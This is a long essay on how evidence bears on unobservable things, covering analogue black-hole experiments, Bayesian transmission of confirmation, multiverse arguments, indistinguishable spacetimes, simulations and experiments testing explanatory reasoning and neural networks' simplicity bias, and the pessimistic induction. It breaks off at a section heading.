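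Jeff Steinhauer, a physicist at the Technion, looked for this effect in a gas of rubidium atoms close to absolute zero. A laser created a sharp step in energy, and the atoms sped up as they flowed over it, moving faster than sound on the far side. In 2016, after 4,600 runs, Steinhauer reported that density ripples on the two sides of the step were correlated as Hawking's theory requires, and that the more energetic pairs were entangled. The physicist Ulf Leonhardt disputed the evidence for entanglement. In 2019, Steinhauer's group reported that the sound had the spectrum of heat radiation at 0.35 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, the temperature predicted from the flow. Two years later, with 97,000 runs over 124 days, they found that the emission remained steady for a time, as Hawking's theory also implies.

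Radoslaw Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argue in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* (2017) that such experiments can confirm that black holes radiate. The gas and the black hole share an equation, but it might stop applying to one of them at very short wavelengths. They therefore also rely on theoretical arguments that the radiation hardly depends on what happens at those wavelengths, whether the medium is a gas of atoms or spacetime. If the gas radiates even though it consists of atoms, that supports this general claim, which in turn supports the claim that black holes radiate.

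In *What We Cannot Learn from Analogue Experiments* (2019), Karen Crowther, Niels Linnemann and Christian Wüthrich reply that this begs the question. The arguments apply to black holes only if our present theories describe black holes well enough in the relevant respect. That is the point in doubt, and an experiment on rubidium cannot establish it.

Suppose a physicist gives a probability of 0.5 to the general claim that anything with such an edge radiates, whatever it is made of. If the claim is false, the gas has a 0.6 chance of radiating and black holes have a 0.5 chance, independently of each other. The probability that black holes radiate is then 0.75, and it rises to 0.81 if the gas is found to radiate. For someone who gives the general claim no probability, it is 0.5 whether or not the gas radiates. The experiment can therefore confirm Hawking's prediction, in the Bayesian sense, only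 for people who already give the general claim some probability.

Even for them, the gain may be small. Physicists understand cold gases well and could calculate beforehand that this one should radiate. If the gas had a 0.95 chance of radiating even if the general claim were false, the probability that black holes radiate rises only from 0.75 to 0.76. Testing other fluids would have the same problem, because physicists know what those fluids are made of but not what, if anything, spacetime is made of.

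## Untestable consequences of well-tested theories

When physicists cannot experiment on something, they can also work out what well-tested theories imply about it. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in the Implied Invisible* imagines a spaceship that sets off at nearly the speed of light to found a colony in a distant galaxy cluster. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, no message from the colony could reach us. Nobody on Earth could test whether the colonists exist, but anyone deciding whether to launch the ship would have to form an opinion about that. Another Yudkowsky essay, *The Fabric of Real Things*, calls it "true, but not testable" that such a ship still exists after it passes out of reach.

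General relativity describes the inside of a black hole, but nothing that falls in can come back out. Someone who fell in could check the description but could not report the result to anyone outside.

Yudkowsky distinguishes between beliefs that follow from testable laws and beliefs that people add to those laws. The ship's survival follows from laws such as the conservation of energy. The belief that the ship hit a rock just after it passed out of reach would be an addition, and nothing we have observed supports that belief.

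### When support carries over

If a theory T implies a claim M, then M is true whenever T is true, so M is at least as probable as T. Anyone who is 95 percent sure of laws that imply the ship survives should be at least 95 percent sure that it survives.

However, the laws imply this only if they hold where the ship is going. A rival theory could have the same laws within our reach but make everything vanish beyond it. We cannot tell the two apart by observation, but the rival should get a very low prior. Astronomers in another galaxy would have a different limit to their reach, so a law that made things vanish at ours would single out our galaxy for no reason.

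We can also be sure of a theory in some conditions and not in others. At the edge of a black hole with the mass of a billion suns, gravity would stretch a falling astronaut less than it stretches a person standing on Earth. Applying general relativity just inside the edge is therefore a fairly small extrapolation, although some physicists suspect that quantum effects would destroy anything that crossed it. The theory implies that density grows without limit at the centre, and most physicists expect it to fail there. The bending of starlight near the sun is good evidence about gravity in ordinary conditions but much weaker evidence about the centre of a black hole.

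Evidence that supports a theory T can make its consequence M less probable. Suppose you roll a fair die, and let T be "it shows 1" and M be "it shows 1, 2 or 3". You then learn that it shows 1, 4 or 5. The probability of T rises from 1/6 to 1/3, but the probability of M falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because the evidence has ruled out 2 and 3, the other ways for M to be true. M is still as probable as T, and it can't be less probable, because T implies M.

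Yablo and Fitelson, in *When Confirmation Transmits*, prove a formula for such cases:

change in P(M) = change in P(T) − change in P(if M then T)

With the die, "if M then T" is false only for 2 and 3, so its probability rises from 2/3 to 1. The probability of M therefore changes by 1/6 − 1/3, or −1/6. They also note, following Matthew Kotzen, that if T ends up more probable than M was at the start, M must have become more probable too. A small rise in the probability of an unlikely theory may therefore not make its consequences more probable, but evidence that makes the theory very probable makes them very probable as well.

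The same thing happens outside games of chance. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013), you learn that a company's revenues rose in 2019. This supports the hypothesis that revenues rose at every company in its sector. But it may also lower the probability that revenues rose at a particular competitor, because the first company may have taken that competitor's customers.

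Scientists often use evidence for one consequence of a theory to support another. Kepler, for example, used observations of Mars's elliptical orbit to justify a claim about Earth's. *How to Think About Indirect Confirmation* (McLoone, 2023) argues that this kind of inference is unsound in general but can work when the theory and its consequences depend on each other in the right way. The paper relates the reasons for this to Reichenbach's principle of the common cause. For Kepler's inference to work, whatever shapes Mars's orbit should be likely to shape Earth's too.

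A theory may also imply M only because someone has attached M to it, and then evidence for the theory need not support M. *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox* (2013) takes general relativity's prediction of how far the sun bends starlight and adds the claim that the radioactivity of water released at Fukushima is within acceptable levels. If the prediction has a probability of 0.5, the claim about the water has a probability of 0.6, and the two are independent, then the combination has a probability of 0.30. Observations of starlight that raise the prediction's probability to 0.9 also raise the combination's to 0.54, but the probability of the claim about the water stays at 0.6.

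### The steps to other universes

Some physicists think that well-supported theories also imply other universes, meaning regions of space far beyond our view where the particles and forces may be different. *Testing the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics with Cosmology* (2014) argues that such a multiverse is a prediction of theories that observations could refute, rather than a theory itself. Whether the evidence for those theories also supports the multiverse depends on how much of the argument physicists have tested.

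The argument starts from inflation, a burst of extremely rapid expansion in the early universe. Inflation explains why the universe is uniform on large scales and why the microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe, has its pattern of slight irregularities. In many versions of the theory, inflation ends in some regions but continues in others, so it keeps producing new regions forever. String theory allows these regions to have different particles and forces, because its extra dimensions can curl up in many ways. Astronomers have indirect evidence for inflation, but nobody has tested whether it continues elsewhere or whether physics varies between regions.

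A cosmologist might give inflation a probability of 0.8, a 0.7 chance of continuing elsewhere if it happened, and physics a 0.4 chance of varying if inflation does continue. The probability that all three are true is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 0.22. New evidence that raised the probability of inflation to 0.95 would raise this only to about 0.27. If the same evidence also favoured versions in which inflation ends everywhere, and so reduced the 0.7 to 0.4, the combined probability would fall to about 0.15 even though inflation had become more likely. The multiverse could also exist for some other reason, so these figures are minimums for its probability.

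Carroll (2018) points out in *Beyond Falsifiability* that many physicists took other universes more seriously when they realised that inflation and string theory, which interested them for other reasons, seemed to predict such universes. That is a sensible response from someone who already believes both theories, but someone who doubts string theory has much less reason to believe in regions with different physics.

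### Weinberg and the cosmological constant

Other universes might also explain the value of the cosmological constant, which we can measure. The constant is the energy of empty space, and a positive value makes the expansion of the universe speed up. Simple estimates from quantum theory are about 10¹²⁰ times larger than astronomers' observations allow. Until the late 1990s, nearly all physicists assumed that some unknown principle made the constant exactly zero.

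In 1987 Steven Weinberg considered what we should expect if the cosmological constant varies from region to region. A large negative value would make a region collapse before life could develop, and a large positive one would drive matter apart before it could form galaxies. Expansion thins out matter but not the energy of empty space, so galaxies have to form while matter is still dense enough. *On likely values of the cosmological constant* recounts that Weinberg considered galaxies that formed when distances in the universe were about a fifth of what they are now, which made matter about 125 (5³) times denser. This led to an upper limit on the constant that, according to *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, is about 100 times the value astronomers later measured.

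Weinberg also assumed that all values below this limit were about equally likely. *TASI Lectures on the Cosmological Constant* (2007) defends this assumption on the grounds that the values below the limit are a tiny part of the possible range, and a smooth probability curve is almost flat over a short enough stretch. Observers should then expect a nonzero value that is not enormously below the limit. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The constant is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹²³ in the natural units of gravity and quantum theory, and the energy of empty space makes up about 70 percent of all energy in the universe.

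If every value up to Weinberg's limit is equally likely, a constant as small as ours has a probability of only about 1 percent. But regions with smaller constants form more galaxies and so presumably contain more observers. In *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg took this into account and found a probability of 5 or 12 percent, depending on technical assumptions. Our value is therefore low, but not shockingly so.

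Carroll treats the discovery as an ordinary Bayesian update over four possibilities. The figures below are invented, but their pattern follows Carroll's account of what physicists thought. The likelihood is the probability of finding a nonzero constant close to the limits astronomers had set by then.

| Possibility | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanism makes the constant exactly zero | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
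| A mechanism makes it small but not zero | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| It is small by chance, without a multiverse | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| It varies across a multiverse | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

The probability of the multiverse rises from 0.10 to 0.49, mainly because its most popular rival has been eliminated. If the likelihood of a small cosmological constant under a mechanism is also 0.10, the probability of the multiverse still rises to 0.33. The rest of the increase comes from Weinberg's prediction, and depends on comparing that prediction with a mechanism that nobody has yet described.

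The prediction itself is also open to doubt. The upper limit follows from the existence of galaxies, whether or not there are other universes, so only the claim about likely values depends on a multiverse. *Fine tunings and quark masses* finds the observed value reasonably typical of those that allow galaxies, but adds that in some models the values below the limit are not equally likely. Other quantities may also vary. If the early universe had been lumpier, galaxies would have formed sooner, when matter was denser, and could have formed even with a much larger constant. *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* concludes that if both the constant and the lumpiness vary, the observed value of each is about 100 times smaller than its most likely value.

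A deeper difficulty is that inflation may produce infinitely many regions. If infinitely many have a small constant and infinitely many have a large one, the proportion with a small one depends on the order in which we count them. Similarly, half of all whole numbers seem to be even if we count 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but only a third if we count 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, taking two odd numbers for every even one. Both lists eventually include every number. Cosmologists call this the measure problem and have proposed several ways of counting, but Carroll admits it is hard to imagine an experiment that would show which is right.

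### Ellis and Silk against Carroll

In *Defend the integrity of physics* (2014), the cosmologists Ellis and Silk object that people could give the multiverse explanation "no matter what astronomers observe", since every combination of values exists somewhere in a multiverse. They add that the explanation relies on string theory, which nobody has verified, and that other theories can also explain why the cosmological constant is not huge. They want physicists to say what evidence would persuade them to abandon a theory, and to stop calling it scientific if there is none. They fear that pseudoscientists will otherwise claim the same exemption from testing. Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science* notes that their standard would disqualify most of the leading theories of the past 40 years.

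Carroll replies that Popper's criterion of falsifiability runs together several different situations:

1. No imaginable observation could conflict with the theory.
2. Some imaginable observations could, but nobody can make them.
3. The laws of physics allow a test, but it is hopelessly impractical, such as building a particle accelerator the size of the galaxy.
4. Feasible tests can rule out some versions of the theory but not all.
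5. A feasible test could refute the theory outright.

Carroll thinks that only a theory of the first kind fails to describe the world at all. The claim that distant regions differ from ours is definite, and we could check it if we could go there. Some versions are partly testable. In one, new regions form as bubbles, and a bubble that had collided with ours would have left a circular mark in the microwave background. Astronomers have looked for such marks and used the results to set an upper limit on how often bubbles form. Carroll finds it strange that the idea should be scientific if bubbles are common but unscientific if they are rare.

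Physicists also have to consider the possibility that the constant varies from region to region when they decide what to work on. If it does vary, they won't find a unique formula for it. Kepler was in a similar position when he looked for a geometrical reason for the spacing of the planets. Astronomers now know that other stars have planets with quite different spacings, so there was no such reason to find.

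Carroll is right that a claim can be true and worth considering even if nobody can test it. Ellis and Silk's remark that a multiverse can explain any observation is partly wrong, because a multiverse does not make every observation equally likely. Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg's reasoning implies that a cosmological constant a thousand times smaller than ours would have had a probability of roughly 1 in 10,000, so finding one would have been strong evidence against the multiverse explanation. But the calculation requires a way to assign probabilities to the regions. Without one, a multiverse gives observations no definite likelihood, and Ellis and Silk's objection still applies. Carroll concedes that the multiverse is hard to evaluate, and that its probability may still be between 0.2 and 0.8 a century from now.

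### The shape of spacetime as a whole

Even without inflation or string theory, general relativity leaves much open about regions nobody can see. Its equations allow many different spacetimes, or possible histories of the whole universe, and an observer can receive signals from only part of one. Norton (2009), in *Observationally Indistinguishable Spacetimes*, compares the observer to an ant on an endless flat sheet of paper that can see only the 10,000 square feet around it. The ant would see exactly the same thing if the paper were instead a cylinder a mile around.

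Malament's *Observationally Indistinguishable Space-times* (1977) defined this predicament precisely. Observers in one spacetime cannot tell it from another if the observable past of every point in the first has exactly the same geometry as the observable past of some point in the second. Malament conjectured that nearly every spacetime has such a counterpart, and sketched how to build one. The method is to choose enough observers for their pasts to cover the whole spacetime, place copies of those pasts along a line, and fill the gaps with any smooth geometry. Each observer's past then appears somewhere on the line, but the new spacetime as a whole can be quite different from the original.

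Manchak (2009), in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?*, proved the conjecture in a way that answers the objection that the filler may be physically unreasonable. Manchak takes infinitely many copies of the original spacetime, makes slits in each where a chosen observer cannot see them, and joins the edges so that the copies form a chain. The geometry continues smoothly across each join, and Manchak leaves out the points around the rim of each slit, so every small region of the new spacetime matches a small region of the old one. The new spacetime therefore satisfies Einstein's equations, and any other condition that concerns only small regions, if the old one does. The result holds for every spacetime except those in which someone could see everything from a single point, all of which allow travel into the past.

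An observer who lives forever, accepts general relativity completely and assumes that the same laws hold everywhere may still be unable to deduce the overall structure of the universe. This goes beyond Quine's claim that people can hold on to any statement by revising enough of their other beliefs, because here nobody has to revise any beliefs.

Norton points out that the theorem mainly limits deduction, and that scientists rarely rely on deduction alone. Nobody has ever seen a join of the kind Manchak describes, but Norton finds it very hard to say what justifies the seemingly natural inference that there are none. Physicists can predict that a radioactive atom will almost certainly decay within ten half-lives because quantum mechanics gives the probability, 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.999. But general relativity gives no probabilities for the different ways a spacetime might continue.

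General principles do not supply the missing justification. "What has always happened will always happen" is false as it stands. People in a universe that will end in a collapse would also have found, every time they checked, that time went on for another millisecond. Occam's razor counts against a universe containing many identical copies of our region, but Norton regards it as a fallible rule of thumb. Physicists usually assume that spacetime does not simply stop where it could have continued, and Norton quotes Robert Geroch's defence of this assumption: "Why, after all, would Nature stop building our universe". But if as much exists as possible, the extra copies should exist too.

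A Bayesian can give the odd spacetimes low priors, but Norton thinks this would only express the same doubtful principles in numbers. He still finds it completely unjustified to expect these joins or extra copies, and calls the problem intractable. It affects even the spaceship, because the laws we have tested imply that the ship will continue to exist as long as there is spacetime ahead of it, but not that there is. Almost everyone would assume that spacetime continues, but no observation made on Earth could distinguish a universe where it does from one where it stops just beyond our reach.

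## Simulations and experiments in which the true answer is known

Experimenters can score reasoning by choosing a hidden answer, providing some evidence, and seeing how close a reasoner gets. They can't do this for a question such as whether spacetime continues beyond our reach, because nobody can check the answer. Researchers have used the method with simulated reasoners, people and neural networks, mainly to test preferences for good explanations and for simplicity.

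### Coins and a bonus for the best explanation

Van Fraassen used bets to argue against giving a hypothesis extra probability because it explains the evidence best. Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, tested such a bonus by simulation. A computer tosses a coin whose chance of heads is 0, 0.1, 0.2 or any other multiple of 0.1 up to 1. Two simulated reasoners start by giving these eleven values equal probabilities. After each toss, one of them applies Bayes' theorem and the other uses

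new P(H) = [P(H) × P(E | H) + b] / (the sum of the top line over all eleven hypotheses)

where b is 0.05 for the value closest to the proportion of heads so far and 0 for the rest. If the first toss lands heads, the best explanation by this standard is that the coin always does. Bayes' theorem raises the probability of that hypothesis from 0.09 to 0.18, and the bonus rule raises it to 0.26.

Douven ran 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses for each value and recorded when the true value's probability first passed 0.9. With the bonus rule, this happened most often around the 100th toss. With Bayes' theorem, it usually took considerably longer. The difference in speed was statistically significant for nearly every value.

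However, the bonus often goes to the wrong hypothesis. After ten tosses of a fair coin, there is a 75 percent chance that the number of heads is not exactly five, and then a false hypothesis gets all or part of the bonus. As Douven states the rule, it can even reward a hypothesis that the tosses have refuted. After 29 heads and 1 tail, the proportion of heads is closest to 1, so the bonus goes to the hypothesis that the coin never lands tails.

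Douven measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities someone gives and the truth (1 for the true hypothesis and 0 for the others). If you give one of two hypotheses a probability of 0.9, your penalty is 0.02 if it is true and 1.62 if it is false. The bonus rule had slightly worse average scores for most coins, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Douven reports that Borut Trpin and Max Pellert extended the comparison in 2019 to uncertain evidence, as when someone cannot quite see how the coin landed, and got similar results.

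Bayes' theorem must be more accurate than the bonus rule over enough of these simulations. Douven used every value equally often, which made the Bayesian's starting probabilities exactly right, and no other rule can then have a better expected Brier score. The bonus rule is better only at quickly raising the probability of a hypothesis above 0.9, and the measure of speed does not count the times when a reasoner does this for a false hypothesis.

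### Doctors under time pressure

Douven argues that speed is sometimes worth a loss of accuracy, and supports this with a simulation of an intensive care unit. Each patient has one of eleven possible conditions, and each test result is like the toss of a coin. The risk of death grows while the doctor waits, falls with the right treatment and rises with a wrong one. All the doctors start treatment as soon as they are 90 percent sure of a diagnosis.

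Each simulation began with 200 doctors. Fifty used Bayes' theorem, fifty used the bonus rule, and each of the others used one of two rules that give a hypothesis extra credit according to how well it explains the evidence. The size of the bonus varied at random from doctor to doctor. After each doctor had treated 100 patients, the half whose patients had the best survival rates stayed, and identical copies of them replaced the other half. After 100 rounds, no Bayesians were left in any of the 100 simulations. The bonus rule was the most common, with an average bonus of about 0.01.

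The size of the bonus strongly affected the results. At the start, the bonus averaged about 0.125, and doctors who used the bonus rule lost more patients than the Bayesians did. When Douven changed how the risk of death grew, a different rule, one of those with graded credit, did best, though the Bayesians still died out.

These results are consistent with Brown's theorem that no method can be expected to lead to better decisions than Bayes' theorem, because the simulation required doctors to be 90 percent sure before acting. A sensible doctor would act on weaker evidence when a patient was deteriorating fast, but the simulated Bayesians could not. The bonus let their rivals reach 90 percent sooner, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. A Bayesian who knew how the risks were distributed and could choose when to act would save at least as many patients, on average, as anyone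 using a bonus. The simulation therefore gives a good reason not to wait for 90 percent certainty in an emergency, but only a weak reason to reject Bayes' theorem.

### A simulated market

De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes (2025), in *Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors*, point out further problems with a fixed bonus. Nobody has said how large it should be, and a hypothesis that explains the evidence almost as well as the best one gets no bonus. They replaced the fixed bonus with several graded measures of explanatory quality and tested these on a model of a stock market in which traders follow four strategies. Two numbers describing one strategy were unknown. Each could take 17 values, which gave 289 hypotheses with equal priors.

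De Pretis and colleagues compared the rules in 20 scenarios, judging each rule by how close its probabilities came to the truth about the two numbers and how well they forecast prices. Bayes' theorem did best in 3 scenarios. A rule that multiplies a hypothesis's likelihood by its Bayesian posterior did best in 15 but came last in a few others. The researchers conclude that sweeping claims for either approach are unjustified.

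The multiplying rule's success is less impressive than it looks. When the priors are equal, the Bayesian posterior is proportional to the likelihood, so the rule in effect squares the likelihood, as if the same evidence had arrived twice. If two hypotheses have likelihoods of 0.3 and 0.1, Bayes' theorem gives the first a probability of 0.75 and the multiplying rule gives it 0.9. Exaggerating evidence is dangerous when it can mislead, but De Pretis and colleagues always used the result that the true hypothesis made most likely, instead of drawing one at random, which protected the rule from freak results. The rules also always agreed on which hypothesis was most probable, and they were wrong in eight cases out of ten.

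### People judging explanations

People seem to let explanation affect their probabilities too. Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, analysed an experiment in which 26 people saw two urns of 40 balls each. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. The experimenter tossed a coin to choose an urn, without revealing which, and drew ten balls from it one at a time. After each draw, the participants rated how well each urn explained the draws so far and estimated the probability that it was urn A. The correct probability is easy to calculate. For example, if the first ball is black, the probability of urn A is 2/3, because urn A holds twice as many black balls as urn B.

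The correct probabilities accounted for 83 percent of the variation in people's estimates. Adding their ratings of the explanations raised this to 90 percent, much more than two extra predictors would add by chance. Douven and Schupbach conclude that people do not simply follow Bayes' theorem.

That seems right, but it is harder to show that the ratings influenced the estimates. Each person gave both within moments of each other, and someone who already thought urn A probable might have rated it a good explanation for that reason. When Douven and Schupbach replaced the ratings with measures of explanatory power calculated from the known probabilities, the figure was 86 percent. This avoids the problem with the ratings, but the calculated measures may just describe how people distort probabilities in general.

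According to Douven, a later analysis of the same data found that people who gave more weight to explanation tended to have more accurate estimates. In other experiments, explanations misled people. Jurors were more willing to convict when they heard the evidence in an order that made it easy to form a story. And when Bes and colleagues (2012) gave people both a causal story and the actual correlations between three quantities, they relied on the story and ignored the correlations.

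In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo had people read about an imaginary alien with two symptoms. Either one disease caused both symptoms, or two diseases each caused one. When people didn't know how common the diseases were, they preferred the simpler explanation, a single disease. Some switched when they learned that the pair was more probable, but it took disproportionately strong evidence to persuade them. Those who chose the single disease when it was unlikely also tended to overestimate how common it was.

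Whether this preference helps depends on how common the diseases are. Suppose the single disease affects 1 alien in 100. If each of the other two diseases independently affects 1 in 20, both occur together in only 1 in 400, and the single disease is four times as likely. But if each affects 1 in 5, both occur together in 1 in 25, and the pair is four times as likely. Counting causes is therefore a good shortcut when causes are rare and independent, which fits Sober's view that how much parsimony counts depends on the subject.

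### Neural networks that favour simple patterns

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes until the program gives the right outputs for a set of examples. Networks usually do well on new cases, even though they often have far more parameters than examples and so might be expected to overfit severely. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, looked for the reason in a task small enough to analyse completely.

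Each input was a list of seven 0s and 1s, and the network had to answer 0 or 1. There are 128 such inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible patterns of answers, or functions. The researchers chose one function as the true one, trained networks on its answers to 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly. A learner that picks one of these at random gets half the remaining answers wrong on average, but the networks did much better when the true function was simple.

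The explanation is that networks are biased towards simple functions even before training. Mingard and colleagues gave networks random parameters and recorded which functions they computed. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how far a standard method could compress its list of 128 answers. The probability of getting a particular function fell roughly as 2^(−K), much as in Solomonoff's prior, which favours short programs. The number of functions with complexity K grows as about 2^K, so the two effects nearly cancel, and random networks compute simple functions about as often as complex ones, even though far more functions are complex.

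Mingard and colleagues also weakened the networks' preference for simplicity by starting them with a wider spread of parameters. The altered networks still fitted the training examples perfectly but made many more mistakes on new inputs when the true function was simple. When it was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. This is unusually clear evidence that the preference can cause success on new inputs, because the researchers changed it while keeping the tasks the same.

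If we average over every function that fits the training examples, all learners get half the remaining answers right, because for each function that gives 1 for some new input, another is identical except that it gives 0 there. A preference for simplicity therefore helps only if simple functions turn up more often than they would by chance. They evidently do in many practical tasks, but we can't use those tasks to check how often the truth is simple when the hypotheses can't be tested.

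### Whether networks find the same theory

If different learners always arrived at the same theory, that might be a reason to trust it. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (*Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, 2025) trained neural networks on simulated motion, first of a weight on a spring, then also of a pendulum, a planet and more complicated systems. They treated networks that started with different random parameters as different scientists. Each network had to learn a quantity resembling energy for every system, and a single formula for turning that quantity into accelerations. The formula was built from 172 possible terms.

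The main pattern of internal activity was strongly correlated across 50 networks trained on the same system, and Fu and colleagues answer their title question with a qualified yes. But they also report that in the simpler systems this pattern mostly corresponds to the true acceleration. In those systems, networks that predict the acceleration correctly will have similar main patterns even if they differ in other ways.

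Another test compared the networks with two standard formulations of mechanics. The Hamiltonian formulation is based on the sum of kinetic and potential energy, and the Lagrangian on the difference between them. When the networks had only the spring or the pendulum to explain, over 90 percent learned something closer to the Hamiltonian. As the researchers added systems, most switched to the Lagrangian.

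Fu and colleagues concede that this is not very surprising. They described the systems by positions and velocities, which suit the Lagrangian, while the Hamiltonian requires momenta, which can be harder to work out. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian also describe the same mechanics in most textbook cases, so the networks may have converged on a convenient formulation rather than on one of two rival theories. And the networks all had the same design and 172 terms, so they were much more alike than scientists usually are.

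### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts planets' positions has discovered gravity. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

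They then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet. If it had learned Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions for our own solar system were poor. They also gave it forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched the model's answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's. In three of the formulas, the force did not depend on distance. When the same method started from the true masses and positions, it recovered the correct law.

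The test was somewhat unfair, because the force on a planet depends on its mass but its orbit hardly does, so a network that sees only positions has little chance of working out the masses. But that does not explain why distance was missing from three of the formulas. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always chose legal ones. When the researchers trained these networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks had learned about as much of the hidden position as they needed to predict the next move.

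In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see and measured how accurately they could read physical quantities from its internal activity, with 1 as a perfect score.

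| Positions the network could see | Score for force | Score for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to have done what Kepler did and fitted an ellipse. With two it had to do something closer to Newton's calculation, because for a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

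The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so the network can predict the curve only by computing the acceleration. Liu and colleagues consider this approach more scientific, but the network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions because noise affected it less. Someone choosing between the two networks by their predictions would have picked the one that represented force less accurately.

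The result does not fully answer Vafa and colleagues. In the simplified simulations every sun had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. Vafa and colleagues had tested whether a network would use a quantity in a new task, and being able to read the quantity off the network's activity does not show that it would. Both networks were trained only on orbits, so we can learn little from their failures about what larger, more general systems can discover.

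### When the true answer is not on the list

In all these studies the experimenter fixed the possible answers, or at least knew the right one. Douven's reasoners knew that the coin's chance of heads was one of eleven values. De Pretis and colleagues acknowledge that they excluded any market their model could not describe. Liu and colleagues point out that extracting forces from a network requires knowing what to look for, which nobody would know if the law were undiscovered.

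Suppose the coin in the simulation instead has a 0.53 chance of heads, which is not on the list, and 530 of the first 1,000 tosses land heads. Bayes' theorem then assigns a probability of more than 0.999 to the false hypothesis that the chance is exactly 0.5, and the explanatory bonus goes to the same hypothesis. The error is harmless for most purposes, since 0.5 is close to 0.53. But a missing hypothesis about an unobservable mechanism may be nothing like the ones on the list, as Einstein's theory of gravity was nothing like the hypothesis of an unseen planet.

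## The historical record of hypotheses about hidden things

Outside the laboratory, nobody fixes the right answer in advance, but later observations sometimes reveal it. People have believed many hypotheses about hidden things on indirect evidence, and some turned out to be right and others wrong. Philosophers have used this record to argue both for and against trusting today's theories.

### Successful theories about things that do not exist

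Realists often argue that science could not work as well as it does unless its theories were at least roughly true. Laudan (1981) replied in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* with a list of twelve theories that had worked well in their day but relied on things we now think never existed. The list includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of early medicine, phlogiston, the ether, and caloric, a fluid that supposedly made things hot. The ether theory of light predicted the bright spot in the shadow of a disc, and Maxwell thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics.

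Laudan also pointed out that theories about real things can fail. Atomic theories explained so little in the eighteenth century that most chemists abandoned them. And a theory can succeed while being wrong about real things. Geology was successful between 1920 and 1960, even though most geologists assumed that continents never move sideways.

Philosophers call the resulting argument the pessimistic induction. Most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so most of today's probably are too. The argument seems to undermine itself, since we call caloric a mistake only because we trust the modern theory of heat. *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* (Ruhmkorff, 2014) describes a version that avoids this problem. It starts from the assumption that most current theories are true. Most past theories must then be false, because they conflict with current ones. By induction,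 most current theories are false too, which contradicts the assumption. The sceptic therefore has to accept the realist's trust in modern science only for the sake of argument.

The induction still depends on the premise that most successful theories failed, which twelve examples cannot establish. Laudan guessed, without counting, that for every successful theory whose central entities we still accept, one could find six whose entities we reject.

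### Theories that nobody had thought of

Kyle Stanford's version, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), is about scientists' failure to think of alternatives rather than about the theories themselves. In mechanics, for example, the evidence available when people accepted Aristotle's theory also supported Descartes's, Newton's and Einstein's, which nobody had thought of yet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stanford concludes that there are probably such unconceived alternatives to today's theories too. His argument only requires rivals that fit the evidence so far, not rivals that make all the same predictions.

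One of Stanford's main cases is heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, called gemmules, which collect in the reproductive organs and grow into similar parts in the offspring. This hypothesis explained why children resemble their parents and, because gemmules could lie dormant, why a trait can skip a generation.

Darwin's cousin Francis Galton transfused blood between rabbits of different colours to see whether gemmules, the particles Darwin had proposed to explain heredity, travelled in it. The rabbits' offspring showed no sign of the donors' colours. Darwin replied that he had never said the gemmules were in the blood. He saved his theory by giving up an auxiliary assumption. Galton then proposed instead that some of the hereditary material in a fertilised egg builds the body while the rest passes to the next generation. On this view,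 the material that a father and daughter share is a common cause of both their noses, and his nose does not cause hers.

Stanford argues that Darwin had never considered this possibility, although it explained family resemblance just as well. When Galton sent him the theory in 1875, Darwin replied that it was extremely difficult to understand and that he could not fully grasp where their views differed.

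The case is strong evidence that an excellent scientist can overlook a whole type of explanation, but weaker evidence that the two theories had equal support. Darwin believed that parents pass on the effects of using or not using a part of the body, and gemmules explained this much better than Galton's theory did. He was mostly wrong about those effects, but they were part of the evidence as he understood it.

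Later steps in the story fit Stanford's pattern less neatly. In 1892 August Weismann proposed that as an embryo grows, each kind of cell receives only the hereditary material it needs. Nearly every cell actually keeps the full set and uses part of it. Hugo de Vries had suggested something like this in 1889, and Weismann rejected it, so he had not simply failed to think of the better idea.

### Keeping the parts that worked

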